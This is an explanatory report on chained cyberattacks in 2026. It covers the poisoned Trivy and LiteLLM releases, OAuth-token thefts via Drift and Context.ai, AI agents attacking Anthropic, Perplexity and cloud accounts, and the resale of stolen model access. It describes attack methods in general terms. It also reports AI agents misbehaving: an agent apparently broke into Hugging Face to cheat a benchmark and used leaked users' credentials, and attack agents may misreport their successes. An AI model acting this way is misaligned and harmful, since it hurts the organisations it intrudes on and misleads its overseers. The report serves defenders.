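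Nobody has published direct proof of the step from Trivy to LiteLLM. According to CloudSEK, the public record does not show which pipeline run executed the poisoned scanner, which token it exposed or which login used that token at PyPI. The circumstantial evidence is strong, however. LiteLLM ran an unpinned copy of Trivy next to its publishing credentials, and its poisoned releases appeared less than five days after Trivy's. The Python Packaging Authority, the group that maintains Python's packaging tools, also traces the compromise to Trivy in its security advisory. LiteLLM had hired Mandiant to confirm the source of the attack, but Dholakia and Jaff still called their account their present understanding.

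### Why LiteLLM was a valuable target

A poisoned scanner reaches the machines that build software, but LiteLLM also runs where companies use AI models, on systems that hold their keys for the model providers. Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found that the poisoned LiteLLM code read the variables where companies usually keep their OpenAI and Anthropic keys. The code also looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging in to other machines.

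LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog. That averages about 88,000 downloads every 40 minutes, so even such a short exposure could matter. The number of victims can't be inferred from this figure, because many downloads are of older versions and automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

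The second poisoned version was more dangerous than the first because its hidden code ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, not only when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. It also contained a mistake that made it start copies of itself until the computer crashed, and one such crash led to its discovery. LiteLLM had reached that computer as a component of a plug-in for Cursor, an AI code editor.

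### The European Commission

The European Commission was a direct victim of the Trivy attack. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, found that the attackers obtained a key to the Commission's AWS accounts on 19 March, the day of the poisoned release. The Commission had received the poisoned version through its normal software updates.

The key gave the attackers management rights over other Commission AWS accounts. On the same day, they searched for more secrets and began exploring the environment. They also attached a new access key to an existing user, which would have given them another way in if the Commission had revoked only the stolen key. The Commission's security staff received their first alerts on 24 March, about possible account misuse and an unusual volume of network traffic. The next day, they secured the stolen key and disabled the new ones. Aqua had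 published its warning on 20 March. Rotating the key then would have been too late to prevent the first intrusion, but the timing of the traffic alert suggests it might have prevented much of the copying.

The compromised account supported the web hosting service behind the Commission's public "europa.eu" sites. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, or 340 gigabytes uncompressed, relating to the websites of up to 71 clients, 42 of them within the Commission and at least 29 of them other EU bodies. The data included names, usernames, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files of outgoing email. Most of the emails were automatic notices with little content, but some may have quoted messages from members of the public. The attackers did not alter any websites or take them offline, and CERT-EU found no sign that they had moved into the Commission's other AWS accounts.

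CERT-EU assessed with high confidence that the intrusion began with Trivy, based on the matching dates, the kind of credential taken and the Commission's use of a poisoned version at the time. The use of a poisoned version is the strongest evidence, since many attackers look for AWS keys. On 28 March, the extortion group ShinyHunters published the data. Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) reported that CERT-EU had confirmed ShinyHunters was behind the breach, but CERT-EU's statement names the group only as the publisher of the data.

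### Mercor

Mercor was a victim of the next compromise in the chain, which came through LiteLLM. It recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for AI models, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). A breach there could expose both the specialists' personal details and the AI companies' research plans. Fortune noted unconfirmed reports that the stolen material included customers' datasets and information about their secret projects.

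Mercor confirmed the incident around the beginning of April and called itself one of thousands of firms affected. In findings published on 25 June, it said that the incident had affected sensitive information for "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use (Mercor, 2026). It said the impact on customer information was also "very limited", partly because many customers do the work on their own platforms. No employee data was involved.

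Mandiant took part in the investigation that produced these findings, but Mercor published no numbers, and even a small fraction of five million people could be tens of thousands. Mercor also did not disclose which credentials the poisoned LiteLLM had taken or which systems they opened, so outsiders cannot trace this step the way they can trace the one into the Commission. SC Media reported that the extortion group Lapsus$ had claimed the theft. Others, however, linked the LiteLLM attack to TeamPCP. Mercor began notifying the affected experts individually on 25 June, three months after the attack.

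### How many organisations were affected

The most widely reported totals come from CloudSEK. In August 2026, it published a searchable list of more than 2,500 organisations it had linked to the campaign, based on about 434,000 files. The company told The Hacker News that the files were stolen material and logs from the attackers' side, obtained from confidential sources.

CloudSEK used two independent checks to work out which organisation each file came from. One used details that identify the pipeline, and the other looked for signs of ownership in the logs. CloudSEK withheld a result if the checks disagreed, and otherwise used the lower of their confidence ratings. It rated a match as high confidence only if the organisation's own internet domain appeared in the material. It gave a medium rating if the only evidence was a code repository's name, which is sensible because an employee or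 outsider can use a company's name in a repository.

The 434,000 figure counts files and transfers of stolen data. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that one file corresponds roughly to one run of a pipeline job and that it had not removed duplicates, so one company with a busy pipeline could account for many of the files. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* describes them less carefully, as 434,000 "potentially exposed" pipelines.

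It is also uncertain how much the list of organisations proves. If the files are what CloudSEK says they are, the attackers did take data from the machines that produced them. But CloudSEK's *Did the LiteLLM Breach Affect Indian Companies?* distinguishes an organisation's appearance in the dataset from proof that the malicious code ran, that it collected secrets and that those secrets left the machine. CloudSEK claims only that the Indian companies on its list appear in the dataset. The list includes large companies such as Cisco and Siemens, but an entry does not show that anyone used a credential stolen from the company. CloudSEK would not say whether it had notified the organisations before publication or whether any had disputed their inclusion.

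Mandiant estimated that the campaign had affected more than 1,000 online software environments, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), written in early April for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. One organisation can have several such environments, so this figure and CloudSEK's cannot be used to check each other. Far fewer organisations have publicly confirmed harm. They include Checkmarx, LiteLLM, Mercor and the European Commission, which all acknowledged that intruders had used the access they gained.

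The number of confirmed victims could still grow. In July, the FBI warned that criminals would probably use credentials from the campaign long after the original theft.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

On 11 May, a separate attack poisoned more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, and two on PyPI, including one from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of installing Mistral's package. On 27 May, however, LiteLLM exposed one of its own credentials.

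A LiteLLM employee published a configuration file that contained the master key to an experimental platform for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed the mistake, removed the file and noted that the key should be revoked, but nobody revoked it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that an attacker used the key to enter the platform on 10 October. To let the platform's agents propose code changes, LiteLLM had given them a GitHub token belonging to the owner of its entire GitHub organisation. The attacker took that token and then used LiteLLM's pipelines to steal two engineers' tokens.

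The attacker first tried to redirect LiteLLM's release process through an ordinary change request, but could not get the necessary approval and used the owner's token to override the restriction. A release also normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker held two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token, though this would have left more obvious traces in the logs.

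The poisoned version went out on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed it shortly before 13:00 and had it blocked on PyPI by 13:23, but took another hour to remove the container images. In March, the container image had been safe because LiteLLM built it from fixed versions of its components. That precaution did not help in October, when the attacker controlled the release process.

Users downloaded the poisoned version about 49,000 times, according to Wiz figures quoted by Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The attacker remains unidentified. Inside LiteLLM's systems, the attacker had looked mainly for tokens that give access to AI models. About four and a half hours after the poisoned version was released, the attacker was testing AWS credentials stolen from LiteLLM's users to see which of Amazon's AI models they gave access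 to.

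## Access granted to AI tools: when an assistant's permissions become the way in

LiteLLM's attacker found a powerful GitHub token on a platform for AI agents because the company had put it there for the agents to use. AI tools usually get this kind of access less conspicuously, when an employee clicks "Allow" on a consent screen and the tool's vendor receives a token for the employee's account. In 2025 and 2026, intruders stole such tokens from the AI vendors behind Drift and Context.ai and used them to enter accounts at companies that shared no other security failing.

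### How an OAuth grant works

Suppose an employee wants an AI assistant to draft replies and update documents in a company Google account. The OAuth grant for this is an exchange between the employee, the vendor and Google:

1. The assistant sends the employee's browser to Google with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes. One scope might cover reading the calendar, and another might cover reading and sending mail.
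2. The employee signs in to Google as usual, with a password and perhaps a second factor, such as a code from a phone. The vendor sees neither.
3. Google displays the requested permissions and the employee approves them. The company's settings determine whether employees can do this alone or need an administrator.
4. Google gives the vendor two tokens. The access token goes with every request the assistant makes and typically expires after about an hour. The refresh token lets the vendor obtain new access tokens without asking the employee again.
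5. The vendor stores the tokens on its own servers so that its software can call on Google when it needs to, as Agarwal (2026) explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*.

An AI agent especially needs the refresh token because people expect it to keep working while they are away. The service that issues the token sets how long it lasts. Many refresh tokens work for months, or until someone revokes them.

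A stolen token bypasses the password and the second factor because services check those at sign-in, and the token was issued after a successful sign-in. When a request arrives with a valid access token, Google checks the token and its scopes. It doesn't ask for a code from the employee's phone, since the real assistant couldn't supply one either. Changing the password may not help, because some services leave existing grants in place.

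A refresh token is a little harder to abuse because the issuing service normally also requires a secret that belongs to the vendor. This protects against a thief who has only the token, but it helps much less against an intruder on the vendor's own servers, where the software needs access to both.

### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. On 19 April 2026, it disclosed that an intruder had entered its internal systems through Context.ai, an AI company that Vercel had no contract with.

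Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes the product involved, the AI Office Suite, as a consumer service launched in June 2025 and separate from its business products. Its agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could also act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to Vercel's Google Workspace.

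In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the product. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users. The theft came before the shutdown, so closing the servers did not affect the intruder's copies of the tokens.

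According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker used the access gained at Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and through it the employee's Vercel account. From that account, the attacker reached one of Vercel's internal environments, moved through further systems, and listed and decrypted customers' environment variables.

Neither company has explained how a token for an office assistant led to control of the employee's Vercel account. One guess, consistent with Vercel's description, is that the attacker used the token to read the employee's email. Many services email sign-in links and password resets, so permission to read a mailbox can be enough to enter accounts the original grant didn't cover.

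Vercel encrypts these variables, which often hold passwords and keys, and a customer can mark one as "sensitive" so that nobody can read it back later. The attacker decrypted variables that lacked this mark. Vercel calls them "non-sensitive" because the customer had not switched the setting on, but they can still hold secrets. Vercel advised customers to treat unmarked database credentials, signing keys and access tokens as potentially exposed. It also warned that deleting a project or a whole Vercel account would not remove the danger, because a stolen database password would still work.

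Vercel has not published the number of customers affected. It first notified what it called a limited subset of customers, then searched its logs more widely and found a small number of additional accounts compromised in the same incident. The search also found some customer accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated and did not appear to have originated at Vercel. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, 180 days after disclosing it.

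Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the case a double supply-chain attack, first on Context.ai's customers and then on Vercel's. The label conveys the danger, but both steps used inherited access and neither required altered software. Vercel confirmed with GitHub, Microsoft, the JavaScript registry npm and the security firm Socket that the attacker had not tampered with the packages Vercel publishes. This mattered because a poisoned package could have spread as the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises did. Vercel has not reported that the attacker used any customer's stolen credentials to enter another system, so the second step may have ended with the theft of those credentials.

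Wiz also lists Vercel as a customer of Context.ai, but Context.ai denies this. As with 3CX and Trading Technologies, a review of Vercel's suppliers would probably have missed the connection, but a list of the applications its employees had given access to would have shown it. Vercel urged other companies to check their Google accounts immediately for Context.ai's application. It estimated that the application's compromise could affect hundreds of users across many organisations.

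### When the Vercel intrusion began

The security firm Trend Micro originally dated the start of this chain to around June 2024. Its revised analysis dates it to about February 2026, when Lumma Stealer, a program that collects saved passwords and login sessions from the computers it infects, infected Context.ai.

The February date is much more likely to be right. The AI Office Suite did not exist until June 2025, so no Vercel employee could have granted it access a year earlier. Neither company has published anything to suggest that an intruder was inside Context.ai before the product launched, though this is possible. A February infection also fits the intrusion Context.ai found in March.

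The claim that Lumma Stealer malware began the chain is less well supported. It depends on outside analysis, since neither Context.ai nor Vercel mentions any malware. If the claim is correct, the attack started with a common criminal tool. Vercel assessed the attacker as "highly sophisticated" because of the attacker's speed and detailed knowledge of Vercel's product, but that assessment concerns what the attacker did after getting in.

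The date affects how far back Vercel's customers need to search their logs. The June 2024 date implied that an intruder might have been active for 22 months before the disclosure, while the later date implies about two months. Two months is an upper estimate for Vercel's own systems, because the attacker had to get through Context.ai first. Vercel's bulletin does not give the date the attacker entered.

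### Drift and its hundreds of customers

The Drift tokens that a thief used in August 2025 already gave access to customers' Salesforce records, so the thief did not need to take over an employee's account. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. There is no comparable figure for how many lost a working password or key.

The theft from customers began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August, according to Larsen and colleagues. Later accounts, such as *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026), date the attack to the same few weeks. But the intruder had entered Salesloft's GitHub account as early as March. Dwell time, the time an intruder has access before the victim stops it, was therefore under two weeks for the typical customer and up to five months for Salesloft. A customer that began monitoring its Salesforce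 account closely on 1 August would have seen nothing wrong until the last stage of the attack, when the theft began.

Larsen and colleagues report that, in each company's account, the thief first counted records such as customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then exported them in bulk. Google's researchers concluded that the main aim was to collect credentials. The thief searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses business data. Support cases can contain such credentials because people asking for technical help sometimes paste in a password or key.

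The researchers also considered the thief opportunistic, which helps to explain the range of victims. Any Drift customer with the Salesforce connection switched on could be a victim, and it became a candidate for further attack if someone had left a usable key in its records.

The thief deleted the export jobs after running them, but this did not erase Salesforce's logs. The thief's requests used Drift's own tokens, so customers could not find the theft by looking for an unknown application. Google published the internet addresses and software labels the thief had used so that customers could tell those requests from Drift's. Many of the addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides where its users are connecting from. Google advised companies to look for any Tor traffic, not just traffic from the addresses it had listed.

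Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August, the day before the tokens were revoked, according to the security firm Field Effect. Salesforce later disabled its connections with all of Salesloft's products. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but the theft of Drift's email tokens proved this wrong. A vendor can easily make this mistake, because the first reports from victims show only which tokens the thief has used, and the thief may hold many more.

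### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, entered some of the internal business systems of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's programme that rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. It reported its findings to Anthropic, and the case became public on 26 October, when the Washington Post described a draft of Cathedral's report.

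Cathedral's agents got in through commercial software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws, and no published account mentions an OAuth grant, so it is unclear whether this was a cascading compromise. It was one if the agents broke into a supplier's systems and moved from there into Anthropic's, but a single intrusion if they exploited a weakness in Anthropic's own copy of a product. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* says the agents looked for ways in through applications connected to the internal systems, which would fit either case.

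Cathedral said its agents found these routes in less than 12 hours. Anthropic responded that the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into software Anthropic had written itself. Both claims can be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful phase, as Le Monde Informatique points out. The failed attempts suggest that Anthropic had protected its own software better than its connections to software it bought.

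The two sides' accounts of the access differ less than the headlines implied. Cathedral's draft lists meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account records, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached Claude users' conversations, source code or model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Nothing reported from Cathedral's draft contradicts this. But staff messages about unreleased models could be valuable to a rival or a foreign government even without the weights.

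Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it "shut off their access the same day" (quoted in Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the weaknesses. It also disabled the affected products until their suppliers confirmed they were fixed, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report summarising the Post's findings.

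Anthropic and Cathedral disagree more sharply over whether Cathedral's conduct was legitimate. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good practice in security research. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the programme's terms and a full log of what the agents did. Third-party software also complicates permission, because a company can invite people to test its own systems but cannot ordinarily consent on behalf of its suppliers. Cathedral says it notified the suppliers whose products it had exploited.

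Both companies had reasons to present the case as they did. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and a government official told the Post that three federal agencies had recently hired it. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly had a part in the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic, as Yildirim notes. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the intrusion seem small. The most useful judgement comes from Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, who reviewed the report at the Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found significant problems. According to 凤凰网's summary, he said that the risk from connected outside applications is difficult for companies in general, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

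### One grant or hundreds

In all three cases, the intruders got in through a product that the target used for ordinary office work. None of them is known to have broken the target's main defences. Google's sign-in checks and Salesforce's core platform worked as designed, and Cathedral's agents reportedly failed when they attacked Anthropic's own software. Arcade, which works on security for AI agents, attributes the Vercel case to a practice much older than AI agents, and sees no failure specific to AI. It blames letting one vendor store long-lived, broad tokens for many users, which makes the vendor worth attacking. The same description fits Drift. AI products aggravate the problem because an agent meant for general office work can plausibly request almost every permission, and a user has little basis for refusing any particular one.

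Drift and Context.ai both held tokens for many organisations, but the damage took different forms. Drift's tokens were fairly narrow, each opening a company's Salesforce records or a connected mailbox. Their theft was serious because there were hundreds of them and because customers had left other credentials in the records. In the Context.ai case, a single Vercel employee's grant was enough, because it was very broad and the employee's account led to systems holding the secrets of Vercel's own customers. To judge its exposure, a company therefore needs to know what each grant permits and what the person who gave it can reach. It can learn little from the number of AI tools it has approved or the size of the vendors. Limits on grants would also have to apply to what they permit and who can give them.

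Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke Drift's tokens in one day because they controlled both ends of the connection. The credentials in the stolen records, like those in the environment variables taken from Vercel, were for many unrelated services, so each customer had to find its own exposed credentials and replace them one at a time.

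## Hijacked cloud accounts and model access as the base for further attacks

An AWS key copied from a company's sales records or website settings can give a thief access to that company's files. The thief can also use it to rent computers and AI models at the company's expense to attack someone else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked largely from one hijacked machine hosted by Modal, but someone who controls a whole cloud account can start as many machines as its permissions and limits allow.

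### What a hijacked account provides

The simplest thing an attacker gains from a hijacked cloud account is computing power, because cloud providers charge by use and send the bill later. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intruder who entered a company's cloud environment through an exposed GitHub token. They switched on AI services, started new machines and asked for a larger allowance of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. Growing businesses make the same request, so the provider would have had little reason to find it odd.

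The account also comes with network addresses that outsiders have little reason to distrust. Firewalls and websites that block Tor or servers with a record of abuse are less likely to block an established company's cloud servers.

Cloud providers also sell access to AI models. Amazon Bedrock, for example, is an AWS service that offers models from several developers through one connection, and anyone holding an AWS credential with the right permissions can use it. A company that has never used AI can therefore still be a useful target. The security firm Sysdig has seen attackers move from using the models a victim already had to trying to enable others.

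An intruder can also install a model. Google suspects that UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, inside cloud environments it had broken into. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) points out that the developer of such a model never sees the user's prompts, so it cannot notice the abuse or close the account. If Google is right, the group wanted secrecy as well as free computing. It was patient enough to benefit from both, since earlier investigations found that it had kept its access to some research networks for more than a year, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*.

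### Google's six-hour case

On 8 September 2026, Google's threat intelligence group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a report on how attackers were using AI. It describes a case from the second quarter of that year in which an attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to collect thousands of third-party credentials in under six hours.

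In *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, Riley (2026) explains that the attacker built the operation from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for agents. The instructions included playbooks for scanning other systems and collecting credentials from them. The agents handled errors and switched between network addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate. The attacker planned and built the operation and stole the credentials within six hours.

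The first victim's cloud therefore served as a base for further attacks, like the Modal customer's machine. The reported total does not show how many organisations the agents reached, because it counts credentials and one careless company can lose dozens.

A person still chose the aim, assembled the tools and supplied the instructions. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that agents carried out the original break-in. CyberInsider reports that Google based its findings on Mandiant's investigations, its own tracking of attackers and activity detected on its platforms. Mandiant investigated this case directly, so the account of what ran in the victim's cloud is fairly reliable. It is harder to tell from the traces left there how often a person stepped in, because a command typed by the operator can look the same as one written by an agent.

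In September, Google said it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, and SecurityBrief Asia summarised its report as describing an incremental shift. But on 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described recent "highly-automated intrusions" by attackers using agent frameworks, which are programs that divide an attack into tasks and assign them to AI agents. On 16 November, Google announced its next quarterly findings under the title *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*. The September statement is a poor guide to what attackers could do by the end of the year. The November title also warrants some scepticism because the same announcement promotes a Google product for defending against such attacks.

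### Unit 42's ten-hour case

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which a human attacker used the AI services of the victim, an unnamed company. The attacker's AI agents got in through a publicly reachable interface and mapped the company's internal services. They found passwords and tokens in its source code, and used the tokens to enter the system where the company kept its administrative credentials. From there, they misused its build pipeline to obtain keys to its cloud accounts.

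With those keys, the attacker could use the AI models the company was already paying for. According to Unit 42, this helps the attacker because the victim pays for the usage and the attacker's prompts are hidden among the company's normal AI traffic. An attacker using a personal account could lose it mid-attack if the AI provider noticed, but to stop abuse of the company's account, the provider would have to consider cutting off a legitimate business.

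The whole intrusion took less than ten hours and used more than 50 catalogued attack techniques, none of which required a previously unknown software flaw. Unit 42 estimates, based on its judgement of a typical pace, that several teams of human testers would have needed about two weeks. Nobody ran the same attack without AI for comparison. The agents failed to plant hidden access in the files that define the company's cloud set-up because a rule protected those files.

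The evidence fits Unit 42's diagram of the attack better than its statement that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously". In the diagram, a person sets the objectives and makes the consequential decisions, while specialised agents do the work and adapt to results. Unit 42 found simultaneous calls to several AI models, structured notes passed between agents, and scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. These findings show that agents did much of the work, but not that they chose the target or decided to demand a ransom.

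Part of the account comes from the attacker, who told Unit 42 during negotiations that the attack had used frontier models and specialised agent software. The attacker was extorting the company and so had an obvious reason to sound formidable. The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page audit of the company's weaknesses, which may have served the same purpose. But the central claim does not depend on the attacker's word, because the physical traces support it.

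The case shows how a victim's AI services can become a base for further attacks, but Unit 42 does not report that this attacker went on to another organisation.

*Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a similar case from the Israeli security firm Sygnia, though one that had less to do with AI services. An attacker spent 72 hours in a client's AWS environment, using AI-assisted processes to simultaneously search for credentials, create new ways back in, copy databases and disrupt services. Sygnia says the attacker also benefited from the client's weak monitoring and identity controls, so AI accounts for only part of the attack's speed.

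### The attempt on Perplexity

On 2 December 2026, the AI search company Perplexity published a post-mortem of an attack on the company. *Autonomous AI Agent Spent Two Weeks Attacking Perplexity to Steal Cloud Credentials* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attacker wanted credentials that could run two of the latest frontier models through Bedrock. The attempt began on 24 October with a few disposable accounts and some quiet exploration, and had stopped by 8 November.

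The high-volume part of the attack started on 2 November. At its height, the attacker sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes (Abdullahi, 2026, *Perplexity Fends Off AI-Driven Attack With 48,000 Requests in 13 Minutes*). That averages about 60 a second, so the rate of more than 200 a second in press reports can only have been a brief peak. The attacker used many of the requests to guess at parts of Perplexity's service that might exist, and others to try to trick its servers into asking AWS for credentials and handing them over. AWS's logs recorded 3,681 failed attempts over 14 hours to find private files by guessing their names. The attacker used more than 40 disposable email accounts and about 290 intermediary addresses to avoid blocks.

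Perplexity said its checks on permissions and on the addresses its servers could contact had blocked every attempt (Markovic, 2026, *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*). Its AI agent product, Perplexity Computer, detected the probing and alerted the security staff. The company had a commercial interest in publicizing that detection. Even so, Perplexity is a named victim describing its own systems with precise dates and counts, which is rare in this field.

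Much of what is known about the attacker comes from a server the attacker left unsecured. Perplexity's staff found it during the attack, with more than 10,000 files open to anyone who visited. The files showed that the operation ran on Cairn, a freely available framework for security testing. The operator gives Cairn a goal, and Cairn records what its agents learn and uses it to assign them further tasks. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 follow-up tasks over 19.5 hours. Perplexity counted 37 times that agents declared a line of attack dead, and later tasks used 19 of these as starting points for something new.

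The files are good evidence that the agent directed itself for most of a day. Faisal concludes that it kept attacking for two weeks without human direction, but a long chain of self-assigned tasks does not show that the operator stayed away for that whole time. A person set the goal and must have set up the server.

The same files pointed to two other companies, which Perplexity did not name. At the first, according to Markovic, the agent found a customer's OAuth token in the history of a code repository. Someone had deleted the token from the current code but nobody had revoked it, so it still worked. The agent used it to take administrative control of that customer's workspace. This would be inherited access, as in the Drift case.

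Markovic's headline presents both compromises as established, but Perplexity warned that its conclusions rested on the attacker's own records, which could overstate what happened. AI agents produced most of these records, and such agents can report successes they have not achieved. Perplexity notified both companies on 4 November. It also said that neither intrusion had yielded credentials for the models the attacker wanted, so on its evidence the campaign failed to achieve its main aim at all three targets.

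### The theft of model access

Security firms call the theft of access to AI models "LLMjacking", after large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Unit 42 prefers "token jacking", which can be confusing because AI companies also use "token" for the small pieces of text they bill by. The thief takes either a key that a company's software uses to reach a model or an account that can create such keys.

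The victim of stolen AI access may learn of the theft only from the bill. Unit 42 explains that many AI providers charge at the end of a billing cycle and set no limit on an account's use, to avoid interrupting customers whose needs vary. A thief with a developer's account can delay discovery further by removing spending limits and turning off alerts. In cases Unit 42 has worked on, stolen keys were in commercial use within minutes, and the charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped them. Unit 42 says victims have little chance of recovering the money.

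Much stolen access ends up with resellers known as transfer stations, which often advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces. A buyer purchases credit and sends prompts to the reseller, which forwards them to a model using one of a pool of genuine keys. The reseller replaces keys that stop working. Many buyers are developers who want a lower price or live where the AI companies don't offer their services. The reseller can substitute a worse model or read everything they send.

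This trade is profitable because the seller does not pay for the access. Techzine reports that one marketplace, silver.inc, sold access at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price while the victims were charged in full. At those discounts, a million dollars' worth of stolen use would bring in $400,000 to $600,000.

Business Standard (2026), reporting on CrowdStrike research, describes "cost harvesting", in which an attacker generates AI activity only to run up the victim's bill, with no interest in reselling access.

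Attackers can also use stolen model access to commit further theft. An agent that tries thousands of routes into other companies uses a lot of paid model time, and most of its attempts fail. If a victim is paying, those failures cost the attacker almost nothing, so the agent can keep trying until it finds another company's keys. The attacker can then run more agents with those keys or sell the keys to a reseller. The poisoned software releases of 2026 add to the supply of stolen keys, and Unit 42 thinks credentials stolen through npm packages could sustain transfer stations for years.

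Each part of this cycle has happened. Sysdig's report on an intrusion on 28 November 2025 comes closest to connecting them. The attacker started with credentials left in publicly readable storage and gained administrative control of an AWS account in less than ten minutes, apparently with the help of AI models. The attacker then used the account's access to Bedrock. In Unit 42's ten-hour case, the attacker used stolen model access to help with later steps against the same company. Neither report describes an attacker using access stolen from one victim to steal model access from another, and the agents that attacked Perplexity did not obtain any model access.

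The cycle also has limits. A provider can cancel a stolen key, or a spending cap can block its use, before the next theft succeeds. Attackers with enough money can pay for models, while those who run open-weight models need stolen computing power but not stolen keys. Free access probably matters most to small operators, who would otherwise be limited by the cost of thousands of failed attempts.

### How common these attacks are

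The cases from Google, Unit 42, Sygnia, Sysdig and Perplexity differ enough in timing, method and aim that they are probably separate incidents. Together they show that attackers have used AI agents to move quickly through cloud accounts, and that access to models is itself worth stealing. There is good evidence of a resale trade, because Unit 42 examined the resellers' advertisements and websites and linked some of them to attacks on its clients.

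No one has published the share of cloud intrusions that involve agents or stolen model access. Except for Perplexity, the victims are unnamed clients of security firms, so outsiders cannot question them or check whether two firms are describing the same event. Investigators also have reason to publish their most dramatic cases, and they see only the victims who hire them. Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026) says that valid accounts and abused credentials played a part in every case where attackers got beyond the edge of a cloud environment. That is useful evidence of the methods used in the cases the firm examined, but not of how many such cases there were.

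Other widely quoted signs of growth have similar problems. The security company Gen Digital has found malware that collects data from AI coding tools, but warns that its figures may overlap and count detections rather than successful infections. Google reports that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. This suggests strong demand, but a shortage of working accounts could also raise prices, so the increase does not show that thefts doubled. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told The Hacker News that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", which includes ordinary uses such as translating an email.

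The published cases could also understate the problem. A company that pays an unexpectedly large AI bill may never call an investigator. Investigators often recognise agents by the notes and scripts they leave behind, so they could miss an attacker who leaves fewer. Cloud providers and AI companies can measure the trade in stolen access better, since they can see when an account starts using models it has never used before and know how many stolen keys they have cancelled.

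## Working out who is behind a chain

When an attacker works from a hijacked cloud account, the next victim's logs show traffic from the account's rightful owner, so a correct trace leads only to another victim. To find out who is behind a cascading compromise, investigators have to answer five separate questions:

- Which machine sent the traffic?
- Which account did the attacker use?
- Which operator, meaning which person or team, set the activity going?
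- If agents did the work, which AI model were they running?
- Which organisation is answerable for the result?

The machine is usually the easiest to find, since the target's logs record each connection's source address. An address identifies a place in the network rather than a particular computer, and providers reassign addresses and keep the records for a limited time. If the investigator asks soon enough, the provider can normally say which customer had the address. But the customer may not know that someone else controlled the machine, and the traffic may have looked harmless. Crosley (2026), in *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark*, points out that the machine the July agents used as a launchpad would have looked like a legitimate research host, which normally runs other people's code.

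The account used in an attack can also mislead investigators. The agents uploaded datasets using leaked credentials that belonged to ordinary users, who appear to have had no part in the attack.

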